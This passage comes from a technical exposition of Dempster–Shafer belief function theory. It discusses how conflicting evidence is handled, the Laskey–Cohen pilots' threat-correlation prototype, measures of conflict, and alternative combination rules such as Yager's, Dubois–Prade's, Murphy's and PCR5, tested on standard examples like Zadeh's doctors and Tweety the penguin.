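That is a sensible thing to want from a doctor's opinion, but the first doctor's masses do not express it. They leave no mass on any set that contains C, which means C is impossible. If the exclusion is open to revision, some mass belongs on the whole frame, and any such mass lets the second doctor influence the result. With the numbers in the table, discounting the first doctor by 1 per cent gives C a belief of 0.038. Discounting by 10 per cent raises it to 0.286 and lowers the belief in A from 0.7 to 0.45.

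The assumption of equal reliability does not support their argument either. Two sources can be equally reliable and still give information of different strength. In Denœux's murder case, suppose a perfectly reliable witness saw that the murderer was a man. That rules out Mary even if a second source gives 0.8 to her, no matter how reliable we had thought that source was.

The same thing happens in probability theory. If the first doctor's probabilities are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, and a test then gives a result that is equally probable under A and B but much more probable under C, Bayes's theorem leaves all three probabilities unchanged. The result doesn't distinguish A from B, and C stays at 0 because no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

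### The charge of contradiction

Tchamova and Dezert go on from this example to a theorem that Dempster–Shafer theory is wrong because its foundations contradict each other. Their proof has two steps. First, no other source can overrule one that excludes a possibility with certainty, so the theory treats each source as having access to absolute truth. Second, Dempster's rule is undefined when one source excludes everything that the other allows. Tchamova and Dezert take this to mean that, under the theory, there is only one absolute truth, which contradicts the first step.

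The argument confuses what a source asserts with what is true. Dempster's rule gives the belief that follows if both sources are reliable. When two sources are certain of incompatible things, they cannot both be reliable, so the rule gives no result. Bayes's theorem is undefined for the same reason when the evidence had a probability of 0. The undefined result comes from contradictory inputs, not from a contradiction in the theory.

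In a companion paper, *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Dezert, Wang and Tchamova reach the milder and more persuasive conclusion that the rule applies only to certain types of situation, which nobody has yet clearly identified. They ask whether a source that places the truth in a set is asserting an absolute truth or one relative to its own partial knowledge. The answer is clear for one type of situation, Shafer's coded messages. Each message is true, so whatever it excludes under a given code is false if the sender used that code. This doesn't apply to a user who writes "not C" and means only "I saw no sign of C".

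Besides distinct evidence, Shafer requires a frame fine enough to show how the bodies of evidence interact. He admits that both conditions leave a good deal to the user's judgement. In his memoir, he mentions a 1984 paper that showed by example how to re-sort dependent evidence into independent items. The annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence rejected it, and it was not published until 2016.

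For defaults, the power that Tchamova and Dezert complain about is often what we want. Ginsberg's hard ostrich rule overrides the bird rule despite a conflict of 0.9. Similarly, once we learn for certain that Tweety is a penguin, no later evidence can restore the possibility that Tweety is a sparrow. This is harmless if Tweety is a penguin, but if somebody misread the label on the cage, the only remedy is to remove the report, and Ginsberg's inverse cannot do that for an item entered as certain.

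## Conflict as a signal: a pilots' threat system and the mass on the empty set

Shafer advises choosing the discount for a source as if we did not yet know what it had reported. Cohen (2013), in a paper from the mid-1980s, found this too restrictive, because people normally trust two analysts less when they contradict each other. Cohen recast Zadeh's doctors as two trusted intelligence analysts who disagree about an object in an aerial photograph. If we discount the first analyst by 1 per cent and the second by 2 per cent, Dempster's rule gives 0.656 to the first analyst's answer and 0.325 to the second's, so a difference of one percentage point makes one answer about twice as credible as the other. Discounts of 29 and 30 per cent give about 0.42 and 0.40, which seems more sensible, but few people would have chosen such large discounts for trusted analysts before seeing the reports.

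We can treat conflict between reports as noise, which averaging reduces, or as a sign that an assumption behind the reports is wrong. Cohen, Kathryn Laskey and their colleagues at Decision Science Consortium, a firm in Virginia, designed a system called the Non-monotonic Probabilist (NMP) that looks for a wrong assumption first. It combines the evidence by Dempster's rule, and if the conflict is too high, it revises an assumption and combines the evidence again.

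### A second radar contact

*An Application of Non-Monotonic Probabilistic Reasoning to Air Force Threat Correlation* (Laskey and Cohen, 2013), also from the mid-1980s, describes a prototype for pilots who have to change route in flight. Before the mission, the pilot knows roughly where one anti-aircraft missile site is. During the flight, radar reports a site at a different position. It may be the same site, which hasn't moved, the same site after a move, or a new one that earlier intelligence missed.

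Five belief functions represent the evidence:

- **First position.** Six nested circles around the point (20, 20), with radii from 4.5 to 60. The five smaller circles have a mass of 0.18 each and the largest has 0.10.
- **Second position.** Six circles around (80, 80), with radii from 9 to 120 and the same masses.
- **Movement.** If there is only one site, a mass of 0.3 supports "it has not moved". Four ranges of distance, the widest from 6 to 22, get 0.15 each, and 0.1 allows any distance.
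- **Earlier intelligence.** A mass of 0.7 supports "the search was thorough, so this is the same site". The other 0.3 is uncommitted.
- **Separation.** If there are two sites, they are probably some distance apart. The lower limits run from 20 to 60.

The centres of the two sets of circles are 85 units apart, which is a long way for one site to have moved, and the earlier intelligence makes a second site unlikely. Together, the positions and the movement evidence exclude a single site with a mass of 0.585. Multiplying this by the mass of 0.7 that excludes a second site gives a conflict of 0.409. The paper's table has the same figure, though its text gives 0.42. The evidence about separation adds nothing to the conflict, because the circles always leave room for two sites 60 units apart.

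The conflict was above the program's threshold of 0.25, so the program looked for a faulty assumption and eventually discounted the second position by 0.4. The paper reports the beliefs before the discount, and the beliefs after it can be calculated with the same arithmetic.

| | Before the discount | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Same site, same place | 0.089 | 0.153 |
| Same site, moved | 0.373 | 0.398 |
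| New site | 0.297 | 0.140 |
| Undecided between these | 0.241 | 0.309 |
| Conflict | 0.409 | 0.246 |

### Choosing which source to doubt

Each belief function in NMP comes with a list of discrediting factors, conditions under which its evidence would be worthless. Electronic countermeasures, or jamming, are one such factor for a radar position. Laskey and Cohen took the idea of discrediting factors from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described an argument as having possible rebuttals as well as grounds. The program also lists tests for each factor, with their costs and possible results.

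The program chooses the test with the highest benefit per unit of cost, where the benefit is the largest reduction in conflict the test could produce. Conflict falls linearly as the discount rises, so the program calculates this reduction by multiplying the slope by the largest discount the test could justify. Here it chose to test for jamming, and the result justified the discount of 0.4.

The conflict itself gave no reason to suspect the radar. A discount of 0.4 on the first position, the movement evidence or the earlier intelligence would also have reduced the conflict to 0.246. But discounting the earlier intelligence would have given the pilot a different answer, with belief in a new site rising to 0.450 and belief in a moved one dropping to 0.175.

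The choice therefore depends on the tests. The formula for their benefit uses the largest discount a test could justify, regardless of how likely the result that would justify it is, so a test for a very rare fault can rank as high as a test for a common one. The expected reduction in conflict would be a better guide.

If no test is worth running, the program discounts every source according to how much it contributes to the conflict. In the full design, the program can also gather new evidence about the conclusion or revise the theory behind an argument, which could change what the argument supports. The prototype included only the tests and the general discount.

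Laskey and Cohen ran two variants. In one, they centred the second position on (50, 60), much closer to the first position. The conflict was only 0.17, so the program ran no tests, and it gave a moved site a belief of 0.43 and a new site 0.09. In the other, they reduced the weight on thorough intelligence from 0.7 to 0.3. The conflict was 0.18, and a new site then had the highest belief, 0.51.

Both answers are sensible if the radar was working. But jamming is no less likely here than in the original case, and the program never checks for it. The missing check matters little in the first variant, because the same discount would leave belief in a moved site at 0.43. In the second, the discount would reduce belief in a new site from about 0.5 to 0.27. Low conflict is not evidence that the sources are sound, so an easy test of an important source may be worth running anyway.

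### Withdrawing an assumption

Dempster's rule can reduce belief in a conclusion, as it did for the library on a public holiday. But it keeps every item of evidence at its original weight, and adding more items never increases the mass on the whole frame. NMP's discount moves mass back to the whole frame. Laskey and Cohen call the process non-monotonic because it weakens an item that the program had already accepted.

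The assumption that the program withdraws is a default. If there is no evidence about jamming, the program acts as if there is none and applies no discount. When a test supports jamming to some degree, that degree becomes the discount. (The paper prints "absence" where it defines the discount, but the method requires "presence".)

We could avoid the default by adding the discrediting factors to the frame and leaving them undecided. The 0.409 would then become belief that at least one factor is present, and there would be no conflict. But the radar contact would not support any position, since jamming might explain it. Without the default that its sources work, the program could not give the pilot any useful information.

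Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 works in a similar way. It accepts a statement as long as it accepts none of the listed exceptions. When it finds a contradiction, it has to give up an assumption, and Cohen objected that the choice of which one was largely arbitrary. NMP chooses by comparing costs and benefits. Cohen's version also measures how well each assumption is supported, and revises an assumption only if the conflict outweighs that support.

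In the same procedure for Tweety, the bird rule and the penguin rule conflict to degree 0.855, well above the threshold. If the bird rule's list of discrediting factors includes "it belongs to a flightless species", the program will find that this holds and discount the bird rule completely, leaving 0.95 for "does not fly". If nobody has listed the factor, the program can only discount both rules, and some belief that the penguin flies will remain. NMP therefore depends on someone writing in the exception, as Smets and Hsia's network does. For Nixon, whose two rules conflict to degree 0.81, discounting both is reasonable because neither rule is an exception to the other.

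NMP has to measure the conflict before Dempster's rule removes it. Cohen's paper proposes a different measure, twice the smaller of the beliefs in a statement and in its negation. This measure is 0 for the doctors' combined beliefs, which are all on the tumour. The Air Force prototype instead used the mass on the empty set, which is 0.9999 for the doctors.

### The same number in the transferable belief model

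Smets also advised reconsidering the evidence when conflict is high, and cited a later paper by Laskey and Paul Lehner on this point. He set no threshold because he thought acceptable conflict was a matter of degree. He wrote that reducing the conflict requires information from outside the model, but he did not pursue that subject. NMP's lists of factors and tests are information of this kind.

Smets traced his decision to drop the division to a conversation with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in an Acapulco restaurant in 1980. Besides the argument that plausibility should never increase, he gave one about random mixtures. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two reports about the murder describes our beliefs. The first puts 0.8 on Peter and 0.2 on Mary, and the second puts 1 on John. We then learn that Peter is innocent. Smets required the result to be the same whether we average the reports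 before or after learning this.

Without normalisation, John gets 0.5, Mary 0.1 and the empty set 0.4, whichever order we use. With normalisation, the order changes the result. If we normalise each report and then average, John and Mary get 0.5 each. If we average first and then normalise, John gets 0.833 and Mary 0.167.

The requirement assumes that the probability of the coin toss is still one half after the news. A Bayesian would disagree, because Peter's innocence is strong evidence against the first report. Adjusting the probability for this gives 0.833 and 0.167, the same as averaging first. So the argument rules out ordinary conditional probability as well as Dempster's division, and will persuade only people willing to give up both.

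In the TBM, mass on the empty set can mean that the evidence is contradictory or that the truth lies outside the frame, since someone who lists the possibilities from imagination may leave out the right one. On the second reading, called the open-world reading, the empty set holds the belief that would have gone to the missing possibilities.

*Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, a 1999 paper (Smets, 2013), gives an example in which this is clearly the right reading. One sensor has been trained on aeroplanes and helicopters but not rockets, and another on helicopters and rockets but not aeroplanes. Shown the same object, they report the following masses.

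| | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.6 | – |
| Helicopter | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Rocket | – | 0.2 |
| Either of the two it knows | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If we combine these directly, "helicopter" gets 0.32 and the empty set gets 0.68. Dempster's rule then makes the object certainly a helicopter, since that is the only category the two sensors share. A method from a 1996 thesis by Janez instead moves the 0.68 to "aeroplane or rocket". The pignistic probabilities become 0.455 for an aeroplane, 0.355 for a rocket and 0.190 for a helicopter. Smets finds this plausible because the first sensor would have recognised a helicopter, while the second probably reported one for lack of a better category. *FNBT* (2025) presents a more recent method for open-world problems, the "full negation belief transformation".

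The open-world reading is of little use for defaults. A default usually concerns a statement and its negation, such as "it flies" and "it does not fly", so no possibility lies outside the frame. Smets accepts that a frame built from a logical language contains the truth by definition. Conflict in such a frame can only mean that the evidence is contradictory.

### Reports about different things

*Analyzing the Combination of Conflicting Belief Functions* (Smets, 2007) critically surveys methods for handling conflict, and considers where a conflict comes from and whether the sources should be combined at all. In earlier papers, Smets had already recommended discounting or dropping a source when the conflict arises because it is unreliable, and extending the frame when the conflict arises because it is incomplete. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*,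 adds that the sources may depend on each other, in which case we need a rule that does not count shared evidence twice.

Sources may also conflict because they are describing different things. Smets's 1999 paper illustrates this with a broken machine. Two sensors point to component 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.8, and two others point to component 2, with weights of 0.6 and 0.9. If only one component has failed, the four reports conflict to degree 0.90.

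A method by Johan Schubert divides the reports into groups, one for each failure, and measures the conflict within each group.

| Grouping of the sensors | Conflict in first group | Conflict in second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1, 2 and 3; 4 alone | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.11 |

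In the third row all the conflict disappears, which suggests that both components are broken. Smets later used the same idea with Ayoun and with Ristic to work out which sensor reports belong to which target.

Two of the totals are above 1, so they are not masses, and they make two of the groupings look worse than no grouping at all. If we instead calculate the chance of a contradiction in at least one group, pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 0.84, slightly better than 0.90. On this measure, splitting a group can never increase the conflict.

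Four groups of one report each would also have no conflict, so we cannot tell from conflict alone how many things have failed. Schubert's method stops when the conflict is acceptable, which favours the smallest adequate number of groups. Even so, the two-failure explanation assumes that two failures are at least as believable as two bad sensors. If we know that only one component has failed, we have to keep the reports together, and Dempster's rule then favours component 2 by 0.59 to 0.39.

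The pilots' system also has to decide whether two reports concern the same object, but it includes that question in its frame. Conflict remains when "same site" and "different sites" are both hard to reconcile with the evidence.

### When agreement counts as conflict

All these uses assume that the mass on the empty set measures disagreement, but it can be high even when the sources agree completely. Suppose that two people both believe a die is fair, and each puts 1/6 on every face. Of the 36 pairs of faces, only the six matching ones have a non-empty intersection, so the conflict is 30/36, or 0.833. With five such people, it is 1 − 1/1296, or 0.999. The two witnesses who contradicted each other about the colour of a car had a conflict of only 0.4.

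This happens because Dempster's rule treats the opinions as independent reports of what the die showed. If five people each name a face at random, they will almost certainly not all name the same one. The mass on the empty set is the chance that such reports are incompatible, and it can be high even when the opinions are identical.

The problem grows with the number of sources, since further combination cannot remove mass from the empty set. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination of belief functions*, point out that after many combinations this mass approaches 1 anyway, so we can no longer tell a real problem from an effect of the rule. For example, if every source puts 0.95 on one answer and 0.05 on another, combining five sources gives a conflict of 0.23 and combining six gives 0.26. With a fixed threshold between these values, the sixth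 source would trigger NMP's search for a faulty assumption, although it assigns the same masses as the other five.

The problem mostly doesn't affect defaults. A simple support function puts mass on two sets that always overlap, so copies of "birds fly" never conflict with each other, however many there are. When two defaults are opposed, their conflict is the product of their weights, which is a reasonable measure of how strongly they disagree. Ginsberg's pairs are slightly affected, since two copies of (0.9 0.02) have a conflict of 0.036.

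The mass on the empty set can also be 0 when the evidence is not fully consistent. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021) study such cases in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*. Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, give an example about a ship bound for one of four Italian ports. An algorithm compares the ship's course with known routes, and a human operator adds a judgement. Every set in the first mass function overlaps every set in the second, so the mass on the empty set is 0. But the combined result assigns mass 0.18 to "Savona" and 0.07 to "La Spezia or Livorno", which cannot both be true.

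Pichon and colleagues detect this by combining the result with itself. Doing this once puts a mass of 0.061 on the empty set, and combining five copies puts 0.387 there. This gives a family of measures, of which the ordinary conflict is the weakest. The decision whether to combine the two sources could therefore depend on the measure used.

### Other ways to measure disagreement

Liu proposed in 2006 that two sources conflict only when both the mass on the empty set and the difference between their pignistic probabilities are high. Martin and others have instead used a distance between the mass functions, which compares the masses set by set and takes into account how much the sets overlap.

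Destercke and Burger (2013), in *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions*, began with the properties that a measure of conflict should have. As Pichon and colleagues summarise them, making a source less precise should never increase conflict, ignorance should add none, and splitting the possibilities more finely should not change it. Distances between belief functions fail some of these tests. The mass on the empty set passes them, as does a stricter measure, which is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any single possibility before the division.

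We can calculate these measures for some familiar cases.

| Pair of sources | Mass on empty set | Largest pignistic difference | Distance | 1 − highest plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical opinions about a fair die | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 0.972 |
| "Certainly red" and complete ignorance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 |
| "Red" 0.8 and "not red" 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Bird rule 0.9 and penguin rule 0.95, for a penguin | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.9 |
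| Zadeh's two doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Liu's pair of numbers handles the first two rows, since one of its numbers is 0 in each. The distance counts a source with no opinion as seriously conflicting with one that has an opinion. The stricter measure gives an even worse result for the fair die. Martin requires identical sources to have zero conflict, but Destercke and Burger's properties do not.

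Martin's own measure multiplies the distance by a factor that is 0 when one mass function is included in the other. The looser of his two definitions of inclusion requires only that every set in one source fit inside some set in the other. Any source with mass on the whole frame then includes every other source, so the bird rule and the penguin rule have no conflict. The stricter definition gives a conflict of 0.33 for the two witnesses. But it counts sets without regard to their masses, so the conflict between two opposed simple support functions never exceeds 0.5, however close their weights are to 1.

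New measures continue to appear. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) covers a variant of the theory that assigns mass to ordered lists, so the order of the items can matter as well as their identity. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) introduces a similarity score between 0 and 1 that reflects both vagueness and closeness. Its formula implies that two identical mass functions can score below 1 if they are vague enough, so the question raised by the die remains.

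These measures are often used to discount sources automatically. Martin suggests estimating a source's reliability from its average conflict with the others, for instance as 1 minus that average. This is useful when most sources are sound and a few are faulty. With exceptions to defaults, it can discount the specific rule, which is often outnumbered but should prevail.

Suppose that "birds fly" and "feathered animals fly" each have a weight of 0.9, and the penguin rule has 0.95. With the distance as the measure of conflict, the two general rules each get a reliability of 0.54 and the penguin rule gets 0.07. After discounting, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.72 that the penguin flies and 0.02 that it does not, because the method has treated the one relevant rule as a faulty sensor.

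## Other combination rules tried on the doctors and the penguin

Discounting changes the reports before Dempster's rule combines them. Many researchers have instead kept the reports as they are and changed the rule. Four of their proposals cover the main ideas.

Ronald Yager's rule, from *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987), multiplies the masses as usual but does not divide. It adds the conflict to the whole frame:

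m(Ω) = m∩(Ω) + κ

Smarandache and Dezert write in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* that Yager thought conflict should count as ignorance because a result reached through conflict is not reliable.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule keeps more of the information by moving each clashing product to the union of the two sets. A clash between "meningitis" and "concussion" therefore supports "meningitis or concussion". Dubois and Prade assume that both sources are right when their claims are compatible, and that one of them is right when the claims conflict.

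Murphy (2000), in *Combining belief functions when evidence conflicts*, averaged the reports and then used Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself, once for two reports and twice for three. With averaging alone, agreement would never strengthen a conclusion, since two weights of 0.8 for "red" average to 0.8. Combining that average with itself raises the belief in "red" to 0.96, the same as Dempster's rule gives for the original reports.

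Smarandache and Dezert objected that Dempster's division gives the conflict to sets that had no part in it. When the two doctors clash over meningitis and concussion, for example, the tumour gets the mass. Their own rule, PCR5 (the fifth version of "proportional conflict redistribution"), returns each clashing product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses. If one source gives 0.6 to A and another gives 0.3 to B, the conflict is 0.18, of which A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.06. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) writes the rule for two sources as

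m(X) = m∩(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ], over all Y with X ∩ Y = ∅.

Smarandache and Dezert concede that every combination rule is ad hoc to some degree.

### The two doctors

For Zadeh's doctors, who give 0.99 to meningitis and to concussion respectively and 0.01 each to a tumour, the rules give the following beliefs.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Mass on larger sets |
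|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on the other two pairs |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 |

All four replacements avoid the conclusion that the tumour is certain, and the last three give answers that most people would accept. Yager's rule does less well than it seems to, because it discards the one thing the doctors agreed on, that a tumour is unlikely. If we share the 0.9999 equally among the three conditions to bet, the tumour gets 0.3334 and the other two get 0.3333 each, so the tumour is still narrowly the favourite. Dubois and Prade's masses give betting probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, which are the averages of the doctors' figures.

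Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule also handle agreement as badly as the disjunctive rule does. When both doctors give 0.99 to meningitis, these two rules lower the belief to 0.98, while PCR5 raises it to 0.9997 and Murphy's rule to 0.9999.

### A third doctor

Yager's rule, unlike Dempster's, is not associative, so the result can depend on how we group the reports when we combine them. Suppose a third doctor sides with the first, so that two doctors favour meningitis and one favours concussion.

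If we first combine the reports of two doctors who disagree, Yager's rule assigns almost all the mass to the whole frame. The remaining doctor's report, which favours meningitis, then meets almost no conflict, and the belief in meningitis becomes 0.99. If we first combine the reports of the two who agree, the belief in meningitis is 0.98. The concussion doctor's report then conflicts with all of that mass, so the rule moves it to the frame and the belief in meningitis drops to 0.

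The other three rules depend on the order too. The table shows the belief in meningitis.

| Rule | Concussion doctor last | Meningitis doctor last | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Murphy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| PCR5 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The last source combined has too much influence, because the rule has already turned the earlier disagreement into ignorance or a compromise, and one cannot tell from the stored result whether it is a compromise or an original report.

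Smarandache and Dezert do not regard associativity as essential, and their remedy is to keep the unnormalised masses, combine each new report with those, and redistribute the conflict only when we need an answer. This gives the last column of the table, whatever the order of the reports. But under Yager's rule the conflict then grows with every report, as it does under the unnormalised rule, and nearly all the mass ends up on the frame. Two opinions for meningitis and one for concussion leave 0.999999 there.

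PCR5 can't be applied from a single stored figure for the conflict, because it depends on which sets clashed and how much mass each source gave them. It can also be extended to more than two sources in different ways. PCR5 multiplies the masses of the two doctors who favour meningitis before comparing them with the third, so the second doctor's support for meningitis adds almost nothing. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a variant by Martin and Osswald, PCR6, which differs from PCR5 when several sources in a clash give mass to the same hypothesis. PCR6 counts each source's mass separately and gives meningitis 0.67.

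Losing associativity also makes it harder to withdraw a report. Ginsberg's inverse works only if the order of the evidence doesn't matter. With the replacement rules, we have to keep every report and combine the remaining ones again from the start.

### The penguin

Tweety the penguin has a bird rule of weight 0.9 for "flies" and a penguin rule of weight 0.95 for "does not fly".

| Rule | Flies | Does not fly | Undecided |
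|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dempster | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Yager | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Murphy | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| PCR5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.005 |

Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's coincide because the union of "flies" and "does not fly" is the whole frame. They leave us with almost no opinion about a penguin. Murphy's rule and PCR5 come close to a tie, which is further from the right answer than the result of Dempster's rule, but they react less to small changes than Dempster's rule does. If we raise the bird rule to 0.99, the belief that Tweety flies still moves in the wrong direction, from 0.46 to 0.53 under PCR5 and from 0.31 to 0.83 under Dempster's rule.

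A better rule for combining the two mass functions cannot fix default reasoning. Nixon's two defaults can have exactly the same weights as Tweety's, so any rule that receives only the mass functions must treat Nixon's near-tie and Tweety's exception alike. The cases differ because penguins are a kind of bird, and neither mass function includes that fact.

Rules from outside the theory of belief functions have the same limit. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which matches rules for pooling probabilities to the situations they suit, analyses a revised version of the certainty factors that Rich used for defaults. Combining a strength a with a weaker opposing strength b gives (a − b)/(1 − b), which the study interprets as the chance that at least one item on the stronger side survives refutation. The rule is associative except when two opposing certainties are combined. For Tweety,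 it gives (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5, for "does not fly". Adding the nearly redundant rule that feathered animals fly, also with strength 0.9, changes the result to 0.8 for "flies".

Smets and Hsia blamed the penguin result on evidence that was not distinct, so a rule made for dependent sources might help. In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo suggests dropping the independence assumption and choosing the combination with the least conflict. With weights of 0.9 for "flies" and 0.95 for "does not fly", the conflict is at least 0.85, which leaves 0.05 for "flies" and 0.10 for "does not fly". After normalisation these become 0.33 and 0.67, almost the same as before. The two default rules are dependent, but minimising conflict does not express how they depend on each other.

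### When the exception is certain

Another weakness of the replacements is that they let a default nearly cancel a certain observation. Suppose we watch Tweety for a day and see for certain that it does not fly. Dempster's rule then gives "does not fly" a belief of 1, and the default that birds fly has no effect. Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's give "does not fly" only 0.1, because they assign the 0.9 that conflicts with the default to ignorance. PCR5 gives 0.57 to "does not fly" and 0.43 to "flies", and Murphy's rule gives 0.55 and 0.45.

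We could avoid this by conditioning on facts that are certain instead of combining them. But we would still have to combine an observation with a weight of 0.999, and PCR5 again gives it a belief of only 0.57.

Yager himself saw the value of the division in Dempster's rule. *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (Yager, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s, calls a combination monotonic if new evidence can only narrow the interval between belief and plausibility. Yager checked Dempster's rule, his own, Dubois and Prade's, a weighted average and the unnormalised rule on two opposed defaults, and only the unnormalised rule was monotonic. He then argued that non-monotonicity is useful because it lets a certain fact cancel a default, and he used Dempster's rule for that purpose rather than his own.

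The same paper contains a rule that does work for the penguin. When two sets conflict, the rule gives the whole product to the set from the source with priority. If the penguin rule has priority, "does not fly" gets 0.095 + 0.855 = 0.95, "flies" gets 0.045, and 0.005 stays undecided. Wilson reached the same three numbers.

The priority rule also handles the distant bird that is a penguin with probability 0.6, which Ginsberg's metarule and Smets and Hsia's networks could not. The penguin rule contributes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to "does not fly", and the bird rule contributes 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.387 to "flies", where 0.43 is what the penguin rule leaves over. These figures are close to the 0.57 and 0.36 given by a weighted average of the two rules, which is a good result for such a simple change, though someone still has to tell the system which rule comes first. When Yager combined two defaults by Dempster's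 rule, he let their weights decide the priority, which for a penguin gives 0.31 again.

### Modelling reliability and keeping Dempster's rule

In *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?*, Haenni (2002) questioned whether the replacements are needed. The argument is that each replacement contains an assumption about the sources that we could write down as evidence.

Dubois and Prade assume that when two sources clash, one of them is right. We can represent this by adding a variable to the frame for which doctor is right, without any evidence about its value. The meningitis doctor's masses apply if that doctor is right, and the concussion doctor's apply if the other is. The masses then don't conflict, and Dempster's rule gives exactly Dubois and Prade's masses, as Boivin's network did. If we then learn that the two doctors are equally likely to be right, Dempster's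 rule changes the masses to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Such evidence can arrive in any order, and we can add it or leave it out for each pair of doctors.

The replacement rules give us no such choice. A tumour is the correct diagnosis for the patients in Yen's table, but all four rules give it a belief of 0.0003 or less. Smets and Hsia's first network would also fail under these rules, because it depends on the division. Under Yager's rule, for example, the belief that Tweety does not fly stays at 0.095, and the belief that Tweety is a penguin falls to 0.1, even though we were told for certain that it is one.

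One argument for the replacement rules is convenience. Modelling reliability takes work and requires knowledge of the sources. An engineer who fuses thousands of sensor readings may lack that knowledge, and may reasonably prefer a rule that gives a tolerable answer even when masses are assigned carelessly. This argument is strongest when the reports are noisy measurements of one thing, which a default and its exception are not.

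### Recent comparisons

Researchers still propose new rules, and most test them on a few numerical examples. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) compares its method with Dempster's rule and Yager's on an example like Zadeh's and concludes that neither older rule is robust enough. Such a test is useful only if we already know the right answer, which for the doctors depends on what their masses mean. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) focuses on the algebraic properties of its rule, which is commutative and associative. Replacing Dempster's rule therefore doesn't have to make the result depend on the order in which reports are combined. With one choice of operators, combining a report with a copy of itself also changes nothing.

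*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) reports a larger test on image classifiers. Three parts of each network each produced a mass function over ten classes of object, with some mass left on the whole frame. One version of the network combined the three mass functions by Yager's rule and the other by Dempster's. Sulc trained each version five times and compared the mass on the frame with the disagreement among about 50 people who had labelled each image.

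| Measure | Yager | Dempster |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 94.33% | 94.26% |
| Rank correlation of frame mass with human disagreement | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| Mean frame mass on the most disputed tenth of images | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Score for detecting unfamiliar kinds of image (1 is perfect) | 0.860 | 0.912 |

The rules classify equally well and rank the disputed images about equally well. The two rows on human disagreement come from a single training run. For the most disputed images, Yager's rule leaves about nine times as much mass on the frame as Dempster's. Sulc counts this in its favour because a reader can take the number directly as an amount of ignorance. The mass is larger by definition, since Yager's rule adds the conflict to the frame and Dempster's divides it out. Using Dempster's rule and reporting κ separately would give the same information.

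Sulc's stronger argument is about training. A network learns by making small adjustments, and their size depends on how steeply the output changes with each mass. Under Dempster's rule this slope can grow as 1/(1 − κ), and in one calculation it rose from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998. The same sensitivity made it hard to combine two witnesses with weights of 0.999. Under Yager's rule the slope never exceeds 1. Sulc could train the Dempster version only by keeping 1 − κ from getting too close to zero.

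Changing the order of combination moved the output masses by only 0.002 in total, and no image changed class. But the average conflict was just 0.022, so the test gives little evidence about cases like the three doctors.

The network also had a component meant to learn how much to discount each source. To test it, Sulc corrupted the input to one of the network's three parts. The component ranked that part as the least reliable in all three trials, but discounted it by only about 0.00005. All three parts normally use the same features of the image, so they are far from distinct evidence, and Sulc suggests that independent sources would be a fairer test. For now, the result does not support the hope that a system will learn the reliability of its sources by itself.

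### Keeping conflicting evidence apart

Some logicians have looked for ways to reason from contradictory evidence without first merging it into one set of masses. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, combine belief functions with a topological model of evidence, in which an agent builds arguments by taking intersections and unions of the pieces it has. Their model works in three steps:

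1. It lists every selection of the pieces of evidence and gives each selection a weight, multiplying the weights of the pieces it includes by the doubts about those it leaves out. These are the same random draws that Pearl used to interpret Dempster's rule.
2. It assigns each selection to a set of possibilities. This can be the intersection of the pieces, their union, or a compromise that takes the largest groups of compatible pieces, intersects each group and joins the results.
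3. It keeps only the sets that meet the agent's standard of justification and divides by their total weight.

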